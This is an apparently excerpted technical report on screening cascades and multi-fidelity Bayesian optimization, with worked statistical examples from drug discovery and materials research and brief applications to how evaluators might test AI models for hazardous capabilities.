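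| Design | Testing cost | Hazards missed | Cheapest if one miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1, 2 and 3 | $14.0 million | 1.45 | $1.6 million to $35.5 million |
| Stages 1 and 3 | $47.7 million | 0.5 | $35.5 million to $305 million |
| Definitive study of everything | $200 million | 0 | More than $305 million |

Below $1.6 million, it is cheaper to accept all 10 hazards than to look for them.

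In the middle row, stage 2 isn't worth paying for once stage 1 has flagged a candidate, even though stage 2 is the more accurate filter. A candidate that stage 2 then clears still has a 2.7% probability of being hazardous. If a miss costs $100 million, any probability above 1% calls for a definitive study, so the evaluator would study the candidate whatever stage 2 found. A test is worth paying for only if at least one of its possible results would change what the evaluator does next.

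A cascade can also fail because of testing costs alone. If a single filter costs a fraction k of the definitive study and flags a share q of the candidates for that study, the cascade costs k + q times as much as studying every candidate. It saves nothing once k + q reaches 1, which can happen if the filter is expensive or flags most candidates.

With enough candidates, even a first stage that uses few resources per candidate can use a lot in total. Drug developers use *docking* software to estimate how well a molecule fits a target protein. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites a campaign that docked 138 million molecules in about 44,000 hours of processor time, or just over a second each. At that rate, a library of 10 billion molecules would take over three million hours. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026) considers libraries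 of up to trillions of molecules, so it counts the resources used to run the proxy model separately from those used for the more demanding evaluations.

### Better tests or more candidates

Screening more candidates or improving the tests can improve a cascade's results. Scannell and Bosley built a model of drug discovery to compare the two approaches. In the model's simplest form, each candidate has a score on a cheap test and a true value, such as its eventual performance with drug regulators. The score and true value are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A developer selects the candidates whose scores exceed one threshold, and a selected candidate is a true positive if its true value exceeds another. The main outcome is the *positive predictive value*, the share of selected candidates that are true positives.

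In this model, screening more candidates allows a stricter threshold. Someone who needs ten candidates can take the top 1% of 1,000 or the top 0.1% of 10,000. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, raising ρ, the correlation between the test's scores and the true outcomes, by 0.1 improved the positive predictive value more than screening ten times as many candidates. In some cases, it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would dismiss a change of 0.1 as experimental noise.

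Because of regression to the mean, the expected true value of the selected candidates is only ρ times their average test score, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value and both are measured in standard deviations from the mean. The top 1% of candidates average 2.67 on the test, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. If ρ is 0.5, screening ten times as many candidates to select the same number therefore raises their expected true value from 1.33 to 1.68. Raising ρ to 0.63 would have roughly the same effect without screening any more candidates.

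In that example, ρ must increase by 0.13, slightly more than 0.1, to match the benefit of screening ten times as many candidates. The required increase depends on how selective the screen already is. The next table uses their model to calculate the positive predictive value when 1% of all candidates are true positives and ρ starts at 0.5.

| Share selected at the start | Positive predictive value | With ρ raised to 0.6 | With ten times as many candidates |
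|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| Top 0.1% | 23% | 35% | 35% |
| Top 0.01% | 35% | 52% | 46% |

Screening more candidates works better in the first row, the two options are equal in the second, and using the better test works better in the third. The third row often applies to drug developers, who screen huge libraries. The first applies to an evaluator choosing 2 of 200 AI candidates, though few evaluators could find 1,800 more candidates worth testing.

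Adding stages is a poor substitute for one good test. Scannell and Bosley simulated cascades in which 10% of candidates are true positives and each test selects the top 10%. With a single test whose correlation with the truth (ρ) was 0.9, it took 14 candidates to find each true positive. It took 33 with two tests when all the correlations, including the one between the tests, were 0.7, and 70 with three tests when the correlations were 0.6. The single test also had the highest positive predictive value. A second test can lower that value if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the truth.

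Scannell and Bosley offer this as a partial explanation for the long decline in the productivity of drug research. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars roughly halved every nine years from 1950 to 2010, even though screening became vastly cheaper. They hypothesize that the most predictive disease models fell out of use because they had led to good treatments, which left researchers working on diseases with poor models.

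According to Scannell and colleagues, testing a few hundred compounds in living animals in the 1930s was a more productive way to find antibiotics than screening about ten million against isolated molecular targets around 2000. This fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ρ, because the earlier researchers may also have had easier drugs left to find.

### Limits of the model

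The model shows the benefit of increasing ρ but not the cost. A laboratory can usually pay for ten times as many tests, but there may be no known way to raise ρ by 0.1. Such an increase is also hard to measure, so a manager who switches to a supposedly better test may never learn whether it was better.

The results apply mainly when good candidates are rare. Scannell and colleagues put the limit at about 10% of candidates and consider the results less relevant once drugs reach human trials. The assumption of normal distributions seems to matter less. When Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar, though they sometimes differed in predictable ways.

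A bigger problem is that positive predictive value is the wrong goal for safety evaluations, which need to find nearly all the hazards. It suits a drug developer, who needs only a few good molecules and can miss the rest. When ρ is 0.5, selecting the top 0.1% of candidates instead of the top 1% raises the positive predictive value but reduces the share of true positives found from 13% to about 2%. To find 95% of them, the evaluator would have to escalate roughly 55% of all candidates.

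Improving the test to a ρ of 0.6 would still help, because the evaluator could then find 95% of the hazards by escalating roughly 40% of candidates. If definitive studies cost $1 million each, that would save about $30 million for every 200 candidates. Screening more candidates against a stricter threshold, by contrast, would make the evaluator miss a larger share of the hazards.

*Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) extends the model by treating a drug's success as a matter of degree and giving it a financial value. In its example of a single trial, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance that a drug which passes will be profitable by 18%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that chance by only 1.5%. The trial passes 39% of drugs, while only about 2% would be profitable, so at a ρ of 0.8 nearly all the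 profitable drugs already pass. With a stricter trial, raising ρ further would help more.

The same trial would pass 39% of drugs at any value of ρ, including zero, so an evaluator can't judge a filter by how many candidates it passes. Mellnik and Scannell also point out that true and false positive rates depend on which candidates enter a test, so two companies using the same test can get different rates. In a cascade, stage 2 may have a different sensitivity for the candidates that pass stage 1 than for a general sample.

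Mellnik and Scannell also simulate a cascade of four stages, from laboratory work to regulatory approval. About 5% of the starting candidates would be profitable, compared with 38% of those that pass every stage. Only 7.6% of candidates pass them all, so by these figures the cascade rejects about 40% of the profitable ones. Mellnik and Scannell argue that weak later stages can limit the value of improving an early one, but the effect they report is small. Raising the first stage's ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 improves the final chance of a profitable drug by 7.6% when the third stage is nearly uninformative and by 8.6% when it is very good.

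A single correlation can also hide a proxy's errors near the threshold. *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization with Independent High-Fidelity Certification for Photovoltaic Hosting-Capacity Planning* (2026) compares two fast models that replace a slow simulation of solar power on an electricity grid. Their errors on a standard test set were nearly identical, but when an optimizer used them to look for good designs, one wrongly rejected 55.6% of the feasible designs and the other 6.6%. The optimizer searched mostly among designs close to the limits of what the grid allows, where small errors change whether a design passes. *Beyond the Score* makes a related point about drug screening, where developers can test only a few compounds, so which ones they pick matters more than accuracy over the whole library.

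### Setting the thresholds together

The example above treated each filter's threshold as fixed, but changing one threshold alters which candidates reach the next stage. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a method for filtering records with increasingly expensive models, illustrates this with a record that scores 0.85 at stage 1 and 0.90 at stage 2. In this cascade, a record that scores above a stage's threshold is accepted without further testing. The three stages cost 1, 3 and 20 units. With thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85, stage 1 accepts the record at a cost of 1. Raising the first threshold to 0.90 sends it to stage 2, for a total of 4, and also raising the second to 0.95 sends it to the final stage, for a total of 24. The method therefore tests pairs of thresholds, measures the error of the whole cascade for each, and picks the cheapest pair with an acceptable error.

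Drug and materials researchers have developed similar methods for *virtual screening*, in which every stage is a computer model. In *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, Woo and colleagues (2021) estimate the joint distribution of scores across all stages and then choose all the thresholds together. A simpler rule, such as keeping the top 10% at every stage, ignores what the stages cost and how closely their scores agree, so it can waste money or reject too many good molecules.

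When every stage is a computer model, the most computationally demanding model serves as the definitive study, so a pipeline that reproduces its choices with less computation may still select molecules that fail in a laboratory. The method also needs a sample of candidates scored at every stage to estimate the joint distribution of the scores.

Such a sample can be small in practice. *Data driven selection of consensus docking pipelines for structure based hit identification* describes a docking search for molecules that act on a protein called ECF-T. The researchers compared 190,371 versions of their pipeline on 212 compounds whose activity they already knew, then used the best version to help reduce a library of 6,505 compounds to 17 for laboratory tests. Many of the versions were probably similar, but the best of so many on only 212 compounds will tend to look better than it is. Laboratory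 tests of the 17 can show how many of them work, but to learn how many good compounds the pipeline rejected, the researchers would also have to test some of the other 6,488.

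## Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization: choosing what to test next, and how

A screening cascade starts from a list of candidates and uses each test result to judge only the candidate tested. Some searches have infinitely many candidates. A laboratory that grows carbon nanotubes, for example, can set the temperature and gas pressures to any values within a range. Because a result at one temperature helps to predict the result a few degrees away, *Bayesian optimization* predicts the outcome at every untested setting after each test and uses the predictions to choose the next one. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes a search over four such variables that found conditions for fast nanotube growth within about 100 experiments.

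In *multi-fidelity* Bayesian optimization, the evaluator can test each candidate, or *input*, either cheaply or expensively. For instance, someone tuning the settings of a machine-learning model can train it on a small fraction of the data or on all of it. An expensive test costs 1, a cheap one costs k, and the evaluator tries to find the input with the highest target value within a fixed total budget. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) states the problem this way and measures success by *simple regret*, the gap between the best possible target value and the best one found by an expensive test. Only expensive tests count toward this measure, so the evaluator can't spend the whole budget on cheap ones.

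### Predictions with error bars

A *Gaussian process* gives a prediction and an error bar for the target at every input. It treats the target values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with correlations that depend on how close the inputs are. The formula for these correlations is the *kernel*. A common kernel gives two inputs at a distance d a correlation of

r = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the *length scale*, sets how quickly results stop resembling each other.

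Suppose the prediction before any tests is 50 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10, and a noiseless test at one input gives 70. The prediction at any other input then moves by r times the 20-point difference, and its variance falls by a fraction r². One length scale away, r is 0.61, so the prediction rises to 62 and the standard deviation falls to 8.0. Two length scales away, r is 0.14, so the prediction rises to 53 and the standard deviation falls to 9.9. These are the formulas for predicting a target from a proxy, with r in place of ρ, so each tested input acts as a proxy for its neighbours without further testing.

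Software usually estimates the length scale by finding the value that makes the observed results most probable. With few results the estimate can be poor, and a length scale that is too long makes the error bars too narrow. Wakabayashi and Otsuka also warn that the usual kernels smooth over abrupt changes, such as those at the boundary between two phases of a material. If a model's practical usefulness jumps at some threshold, as SecureBio suggests it can, a Gaussian process would smooth over the jump too.

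The evaluator also needs a meaningful distance between inputs. Temperature and the amount of further training a model receives both have one, but routes to a pathogen don't. To learn about one route from another, the evaluator would have to describe the routes by features, such as the number of laboratory steps, or estimate the correlations between them from data.

### A scaled copy plus a discrepancy

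Cheap results can inform predictions of the target only if the statistical model links the two. The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed one of the most popular links in 2000. Do and Zhang (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, a review of the field, write it for two fidelities as

f_H(x) = b f_L(x) + δ(x),

where f_H is the target, f_L is the proxy, b is a constant scale factor and δ is a discrepancy that varies with the input. The proxy and the discrepancy each have their own Gaussian process, and the two are independent.

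Cheap tests provide information about f_L. Expensive tests provide the information about b and δ, most clearly at inputs where the evaluator also has a cheap result. The evaluator estimates b from how much the target rises when the proxy rises, and δ is what remains. A constant offset becomes the average of δ.

In multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization, a definitive result for one candidate also helps correct the proxy for similar candidates, provided the proxy's bias varies smoothly. If the proxy is 12 points too low at one temperature, it is probably about 12 points too low a degree away. Bias that varies between candidates was much harder to deal with in the earlier sections, because a definitive result for one candidate did nothing to correct the proxy for another.

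*MUMBO* (Moss, Leslie and Rayson, 2020) uses a standard test problem that shows how much this can help. The target is a wavy curve, and the roughest proxy costs a fifth as much. Rearranging the paper's formulas gives b = 2 and δ(x) = 1 − 10x, so the discrepancy is a straight line. An evaluator who knew in advance that it was straight could generally find the scale factor, slope and intercept from three noiseless expensive tests at inputs with cheap results. After that, cheap tests alone would give the target exactly. Real discrepancies are rarely so simple, but a few expensive tests can correct many cheap ones as long as the discrepancy is smoother than the target.

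The model also implies a correlation between proxy and target. If the proxy and the discrepancy have standard deviations σ_L and σ_δ, then

ρ² = b²σ_L² / (b²σ_L² + σ_δ²).

With σ_L = 10, b = 0.8 and σ_δ = 6, the target has a standard deviation of 10 and ρ is 0.8. The scale factor b equals ρ here only because the proxy and target have the same spread. Recording the proxy in different units would change b but not ρ. This ρ is calculated over all the pairs of proxy and target functions that remain plausible given the results so far, so it can differ between inputs and change during the search.

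Models that correct the proxy's output assume that once the evaluator knows the proxy value at an input, proxy values elsewhere add no information about the target at that input. This assumption fails if the proxy has the right shape in the wrong place, as when a simulation puts the best temperature 20 degrees too low. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) describes alternative models that shift or stretch the inputs instead.

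### The loop

The search then repeats a few steps:

1. Test a few inputs at both fidelities.
2. Fit the two Gaussian processes and the scale factor to all the results so far.
3. Score every combination of input and fidelity by the expected benefit of the test divided by its cost.
4. Run the test with the highest score and add its result to the data.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop.

The loop in *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) stops when the budget runs out. Wakabayashi and Otsuka instead stop when results no longer improve or when a result meets a preset goal.

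Step 1 can take a large part of a small budget. Moss and colleagues start each of their standard test problems with twice as many random inputs as the problem has variables, and they test each input at every fidelity. For their six-variable problem, whose four fidelities cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units, this comes to 12 × 1,111 = 13,332 units, or more than 13 of the most expensive tests. Their performance results count only what the search spends after these initial tests, so an evaluator planning a budget from those results should add the initial cost.

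Step 3 depends on accurate costs. Song, Chen and Yue (2018), in *A General Framework for Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, re-examined a cosmology problem in which earlier researchers had estimated the cost of a calculation as the number of data points times the number of grid points. That formula gave the cheapest version a k of 0.001. But Song and colleagues found that the coarsest grid gave the same integrals as the finest, so only the number of data points mattered, which makes k about 0.5. Do and Zhang note that many scoring rules also assume the cost is the same for every input, which may be unrealistic when a simulation takes longer for some designs than for others.

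The loop also needs each result before it can choose the next test. Active Site's trial took more than a year, so ten such trials in sequence would take more than a decade. The method would be easier to use for evaluating AI models if the expensive test took days, as it would if experts spent a session trying to get dangerous help from a model. However, such a session would measure the real target less directly than a trial.

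### One step at a single input

Suppose the current prediction of the target at some input is 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Let ρ be 0.8 and k be 0.1, and assume that neither test has noise. As in any prediction from a correlated measurement, the cheap test leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance, so it reduces the variance from 100 to 36. The remaining 36 comes from the discrepancy, which no cheap test can measure.

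| Test at this input | Cost | Variance removed | Removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, before any other | 0.1 | 64 | 640 |
| Expensive, before any other | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheap, a second time | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive, after the cheap one | 1 | 36 | 36 |

The cheap test is the best purchase at first, but repeating it is worthless because it has no noise. If it were noisy, repeats would help a little, but no number of them would reduce the last 36 units. Only an expensive test at this input removes all of them, though one at a nearby input removes some.

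For this one input, running both tests is wasteful, because together they cost 1.1 and the expensive test alone would have given the same answer for 1. The cheap test saves money because its result often makes the expensive one unnecessary. Suppose the best target value so far is 65. If the cheap result is one standard deviation below expectation, the prediction falls to 52, with a standard deviation of 6, so the input has little chance of beating 65. If the cheap result is 1.5 standard deviations above, the prediction rises to 72, and an expensive test is clearly worthwhile.

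The saving grows with the number of inputs. An evaluator might have a budget of 20 units and 100 inputs that are too far apart for a test of one to help predict another. If the evaluator spends the whole budget on 20 expensive tests, the best input found will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the evaluator instead spends 10 units testing all 100 cheaply and the other 10 on expensive tests of the top ten, the best input found will be roughly 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

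This is why such methods start with cheap tests and finish with expensive ones. At the start, the evaluator knows little about any input, and cheap tests reduce most of that uncertainty. As cheap results accumulate, the remaining uncertainty about the promising inputs increasingly comes from the discrepancy between cheap and expensive results, which only expensive tests can reduce. A search scored by simple regret also needs at least one expensive result to be scored on.

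### Expected improvement per unit cost

Most scoring rules, or *acquisition functions*, depend on how promising an input is as well as how much variance a test would remove. Learning the exact value of an input that is almost certainly bad doesn't help to find the best one.

*Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting failures to beat it as zero. For a prediction μ with standard deviation σ and a current best value f*, it is

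EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f*) / σ,

where φ and Φ are the height of the standard normal curve and the area to its left. The first term favours inputs with good predictions and the second favours uncertain ones. For example, with a best value of 70, an input at 68 ± 2 and another at 60 ± 10 both have a 16% chance of beating it. But the expected improvement is 0.17 points for the first and 0.83 for the second, because the more uncertain input could win by more.

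Do and Zhang describe one of the first multi-fidelity versions, which Huang and colleagues published in 2006. Without noise, it multiplies the expected improvement by the correlation between the chosen fidelity and the target, and by the cost of an expensive test relative to the chosen one. For two fidelities, this gives

cheap score = EI × ρ / k, expensive score = EI.

For the input in the worked step, with a best value of 65, the expected improvement is 2.0 points. The cheap test therefore scores 16 and the expensive test 2. Once the evaluator has the cheap result, a second cheap test scores zero because it would add no information. The expensive test then scores 7.4 if the cheap result was the good one and 0.03 if it was the bad one.

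The rule is simple to compute and still in use. *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026) scales the logarithm of expected improvement by the same two factors, cost ratio and correlation. But the reasoning behind the rule is loose. A cheap test can't improve on the best expensive result, so the rule assigns it an improvement that only an expensive test could deliver, then multiplies that by ρ. The definition of expected improvement doesn't imply that ρ is the right discount.

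### Max-value entropy search

Information-based rules avoid this problem by scoring each test on how much the evaluator would learn from it about the answer. Moss and colleagues use *max-value entropy search*, in which the score is how much the test would reduce uncertainty about M, the highest target value anywhere. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty in bits, and halving the standard deviation of a normal distribution lowers its entropy by one bit.

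Working this out directly would mean recomputing the distribution of M for every possible result of every possible test. The rule takes a shortcut. The information that a test result y provides about M equals the information that M would provide about y, so the score is

[entropy of y − average entropy of y given M] / cost of the test.

The right-hand version is easier because M has a simple effect on the prediction. If M, the highest value anywhere, is 70, the target at this input can't exceed 70, which cuts off the upper part of its distribution. The computer draws several plausible values of M from the current Gaussian process, calculates how much each one narrows the prediction, and averages the results.

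For the expensive test and one value of M, the information is

γφ(γ) / (2Φ(γ)) − ln Φ(γ), with γ = (M − μ) / σ,

divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. In the worked step, μ is 60 and σ is 10. If M is 70, γ is 1 and the expensive test provides 0.46 bits. For the cheap test, the formula contains an integral that the computer has to evaluate numerically, and with ρ = 0.8 the result is 0.20 bits. Dividing by cost gives 0.46 bits per unit for the expensive test and 2.0 for the cheap one, so this rule also buys the cheap test first.

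However, it scores the cheap test above the expensive one by a smaller margin. The next table gives the cheap test's score divided by the expensive test's score at the same input.

| Rule | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted expected improvement | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Variance removed per unit of cost | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Max-value entropy search, M = 70 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

When the cheap test costs half as much as the expensive one, it still scores higher under expected improvement, but the expensive test scores higher under max-value entropy search. M, the maximum value of the expensive result, is an exact upper limit on that result but only an approximate one on the cheap result. The cheap test therefore provides less than half as much information about M, even though it removes 64% of the variance in the expensive result.

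The entropy rule's choice of fidelity also depends more on how promising the input is. If the prediction is 70 instead of 60, with the same standard deviation, M = 70 cuts the distribution exactly in half, so the expensive test provides 1 bit and the cheap test 0.38. With a k of 0.4, the rule would choose the cheap test at the input with a prediction of 60 and the expensive test at the input with a prediction of 70. Cost-weighted expected improvement would choose the cheap test at both, since ρ/k is the same. Max-value entropy search therefore moves to expensive tests somewhat earlier for the inputs most likely to be best.

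Older information-based rules were designed to find the best input. This requires approximating a distribution with as many dimensions as there are variables, which becomes impractical beyond a few variables. MUMBO instead targets the highest value, which is a single number however many variables there are, and the computation needed for its score grows only in proportion to the number of variables. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Approach to Constrained Multi-Fidelity Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) extends information gain per unit cost to searches with several goals and constraints.

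Both rules choose the input and the fidelity together. Other methods choose the input first, as though every test were expensive, and then choose the fidelity. Lu and colleagues prefer choosing in two steps because it is easier to compute and to analyse. Their method picks inputs by an *upper confidence bound*, the prediction plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and they prove a limit on its regret. They criticize information-based methods for lacking such guarantees, although Song and colleagues had already proved one for their information-based method. Song and colleagues also point out that one two-step method will probably keep buying expensive tests when the proxy differs from the target only by a constant, even though cheap tests are just as useful in that case. For an evaluator who can afford only twenty expensive tests, avoiding that mistake probably matters more than having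 a guarantee about long searches.

### Returning to cheap tests

Unlike a cascade, a multi-fidelity search can return to cheap tests at any time, and it uses its own results to estimate how tests at different fidelities are related.

Song and colleagues' method works in rounds. Each round begins with cheap tests, chosen one at a time to provide the most information about the target function per unit cost. The cheap tests stop when an expensive test would provide more information per unit cost, when the total information gained in the round is too small relative to its cost, or when the remaining budget is needed for one expensive test. The method then runs that expensive test at an input chosen by an ordinary single-fidelity rule, updates the predictions and starts the next round.

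Going back makes sense because an expensive test can make cheap tests elsewhere more informative. Suppose the discrepancy's length scale is four times the proxy's, and the evaluator has run both tests at one input. At a second input two proxy length scales away, those results barely reduce the uncertainty about the proxy's value, but they remove 78% of the discrepancy's variance. With the standard deviations used above, ρ at the second input rises from 0.80 to 0.94, so a cheap test there would remove 89% of the remaining variance instead of 64%.

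The search can also return to an input that looked bad. In the worked step, the disappointing cheap result lowered the prediction to 52 ± 6, and a cascade would have dropped the input there. Suppose an expensive test at a neighbouring input then comes out 12 points higher than its cheap result implied, and the discrepancies at the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The prediction for the first input rises by 10.8 points to 62.8, and its standard deviation falls to 2.6. Its expected improvement over a best value of 65 rises from 0.03 to 0.29 points, so the search may return to it.

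Early in a search, the relation between cheap and expensive results is estimated from only a few pairs, so the estimate can be unreliable. With a k of 0.1, a cheap test removes nine times as much variance per unit cost as an expensive one if ρ is 0.95, but only about 1.2 times as much if ρ is 0.34, and ten pairs may not be enough to distinguish these two values of ρ. A search that treats its first estimate of ρ as exact can therefore run far too many cheap tests before the expensive results correct the estimate. Lu and colleagues widen their error bars to allow for uncertainty in the estimated relation, which should make this less likely.

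Unlike a cascade, the loop can end without a definitive result for the winner. MUMBO returns the input with the best predicted target value among those it has tested, and that input may have had only a cheap test. An evaluator who needs confirmation has to reserve enough of the budget for a final expensive test before the search begins.

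## When cheap data make the search worse

A search that uses a cheap proxy can end up costing more than one that ignores it. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, ran both kinds of search on the same problems to see when this happens. They first ran a search with expensive tests alone and recorded how far it reduced the regret, the shortfall from the best possible target value. They then compared what each search had spent by the time it achieved 90% of that reduction:

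saving = (cost without proxy − cost with proxy) / cost without proxy.

If the search without the proxy needs 40 units and the search with it needs 20, the saving is 0.5. A negative saving means that the search needed more units with the proxy than without it.

The reported savings are averages over 20 pairs of runs. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues set the saving to −1 whenever the run with the proxy never reached the 90% mark, whatever it actually cost, which makes negative averages hard to interpret. Suppose the budget is 50 units and the run with the proxy fails. If the search without the proxy needed only 10 units, the true saving is below −4. If that search needed 45, the true saving could be anything below −0.11.

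### Five tasks with good and bad proxies

Two of the tasks use standard mathematical test functions, Branin with two variables and Park with four. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues distorted each function by an adjustable amount to create better and worse proxies.

The other three tasks use chemical data. One is a search through 608 porous materials for the best at separating xenon from krypton, where the full simulation takes 230 minutes and the proxy simulation takes 15. Another uses the measured solvation energies (the energy change when a molecule dissolves) of 641 molecules, with a computer simulation as the proxy. The last is a search for the most polarizable of 1,134 molecules, with a quantum-chemistry calculation as the proxy for measurement.

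The table gives the saving under the better of two acquisition rules, expected improvement and max-value entropy search, except in the last row, which gives the saving under each. R² is ρ², the share of the target's variance that the proxy explains.

| Task | k | R² | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, good proxy | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Park, good proxy | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Branin, poor proxy | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.07 |
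| Park, poor proxy | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Porous materials | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Solvation energy | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarizability | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polarizability, proxy made worse | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 (entropy search) or −1 (expected improvement) |

In the porous-materials and polarizability tasks, the search ran about four cheap proxy tests for every expensive one. Given the relative costs of the tests, the proxy tests took up about 21% of the spending in the first task and 40% in the second.

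An average saving of −1 suggests that nearly every run with expected improvement missed the 90% mark. But Sabanza-Gil and colleagues raised the proxy's cost and lowered its quality at the same time, so this result doesn't show which change was responsible. They also varied the two separately on Branin and Park, where savings generally shrank as the proxy became more expensive or less accurate, and a proxy uncorrelated with the target always made the search worse.

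The savings also depend on the 90% mark. On both test functions, they turned negative when Sabanza-Gil and colleagues required the search with the proxy to match the full final result of the search without it, and also when the required improvement was very small. An evaluator who needs the very best candidate, not just a good one, may therefore do worse with a proxy that looks helpful in the table.

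### A rule of thumb

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest using a proxy in a search if k is below about 0.1 and R² is above about 0.8 (a ρ of 0.89). They present these thresholds as a guide, not a guarantee.

The evidence for the exact cutoffs is thin. The polarizability task broke the cost rule, with a k of 0.167, and still saved 56%. None of the chemistry tasks had an R² between 0.49 and 0.88, so we can't tell from them whether the R² cutoff should be 0.8 or 0.6. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues also cite an earlier study of electronic band gaps that succeeded with a proxy whose R² was 0.84, but that doesn't show that a proxy with an R² of 0.7 would fail. Three of the seven authors work for a company that sells software for automated laboratories, though they report the failures as plainly as the successes.

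When k is 0.1, a proxy needs an R² of only 0.33 to break even in estimating an average, so the rule of thumb is much stricter than that. When k is 0.5, the proxy needs an R² of 0.89, and every proxy that did badly in the table falls short of this. Those failures therefore don't show that a search needs a better proxy than an estimate does.

The rule is also hard to apply in advance. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated R² from 100 inputs that had both cheap and expensive results. With a k of 0.1, running both tests on that many inputs would cost 110 units, more than twice the largest budget in the study. In their searches, a tenth of the budget went to initial tests, and half of that tenth paid for at most three expensive ones. They suggest estimating R² from these initial tests, but three pairs are too few to calculate Fisher's interval.

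### How the search goes wrong

Only expensive tests show how far the proxy is from the target. Where none have been run, the statistical model assumes the proxy is about as accurate as elsewhere. Suppose the first expensive tests all fall where the proxy is right to within about 2 points, and the best result so far is 70. At a distant input, the proxy gives 80 but the true value is 60. The model predicts roughly 80 ± 2 at that input, so the search moves there. A single expensive test there would reveal the error, because 60 is ten standard deviations from the prediction.

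The search may not reach that test for a long time. Under cost-weighted expected improvement, a cheap test scores higher than an expensive one at the same input until ρ falls below k. This ρ describes only the uncertainty that remains at that input. If k is 0.1, the expensive test scores higher only once the cheap one would remove less than 1% of the remaining variance, and if k is 0.001, less than one millionth. Even then, another untested input is usually nearby, so a very cheap proxy can keep the search near the proxy's own optimum.

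In *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, Zanjani Foumani, Shishehbor and colleagues (2022) used a multi-fidelity search from the software library BoTorch to look for the minimum of a test function called Borehole. The true minimum is 3.98, but the search settled on 10.02. It rarely chose an expensive test because each one cost 1,000 units. The search stopped after 50 tests without improvement, but removing this stopping rule did not make the answer more accurate.

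A search can also run out of money if its cheap tests are not so cheap. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2023) reports a search where the target is a six-variable test function, the proxy is an unrelated function, and k is 0.2. The search with the proxy never caught up with the search without it. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it used too many tests learning that the two functions were unrelated. When they raised k to 0.8, one version of the search still spent 82% of its budget on the useless proxy.

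Even a proxy with a high R² is useful only if the model can represent its relationship to the target. In another experiment, Mikkola and colleagues used the negative of the target as the proxy. Its R² is 1, and a model that allowed a negative scale factor could recover the target exactly. But the standard model in both this study and Sabanza-Gil's assumes that the correlation between fidelities is never negative, so it can't use this proxy.

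### Bounding the loss

Mikkola and colleagues propose a safeguard called rMFBO, for robust multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization. It runs an ordinary multi-fidelity search alongside a second search that proposes only expensive tests. At each step, it accepts the multi-fidelity proposal if two conditions hold:

1. The multi-fidelity model can already predict the target, with a standard deviation of at most c₁, at the input that the second search wants to test.
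2. The multi-fidelity proposal would provide at least c₂ of information about the highest target value per unit of cost.

If either condition fails, rMFBO runs the expensive test that the second search proposed. If both hold, it runs the multi-fidelity proposal and gives the second search the model's prediction in place of a real result, so that search can continue almost as though it had run its own test.

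Mikkola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, rMFBO's final regret exceeds that of a search without the proxy by at most

ε × max(T M dᵀ⁺¹, 2),

where T is the number of expensive tests the budget would buy, d is the number of variables, and M is at least 1 and measures how sensitive the search is to small changes in its data. The evaluator controls ε through c₁. For a bound with a nominal probability of 90%, c₁ is about ε/2.15. The proof also gives rMFBO one extra expensive test.

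Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that this bound grows so fast that it is of little use beyond the first few tests. With two variables and ten expensive tests, the expression in brackets is at least 10 × 2¹¹ = 20,480. If the target ranges from 0 to 1, limiting the loss to 0.1 would require a c₁ of about 0.000002, so rMFBO would reject almost every cheap test. Mikkola and colleagues set c₁ to 0.1 in their experiments.

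The proof also assumes that the evaluator knows how the proxy and target are correlated, but the evaluator usually doesn't. The first condition depends on the multi-fidelity model's own error bars, which are too narrow when the model relies on a bad proxy.

The experiments are more reassuring than the theorem. With the unrelated proxy, rMFBO performed similarly to the search without a proxy. Its performance also held steady when Mikkola and colleagues set the model to assume that the proxy was more and more reliable, a change that made the ordinary multi-fidelity search fail.

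The safeguard can slow the search when the proxy is good. Mikkola and colleagues tuned a model that predicts diabetes progression, using a version with 10 decision trees as a proxy for one with 100. rMFBO did about as well as the ordinary multi-fidelity search with one acquisition rule. With another, it led for the first half of the budget and then fell behind.

### Dropping biased proxies

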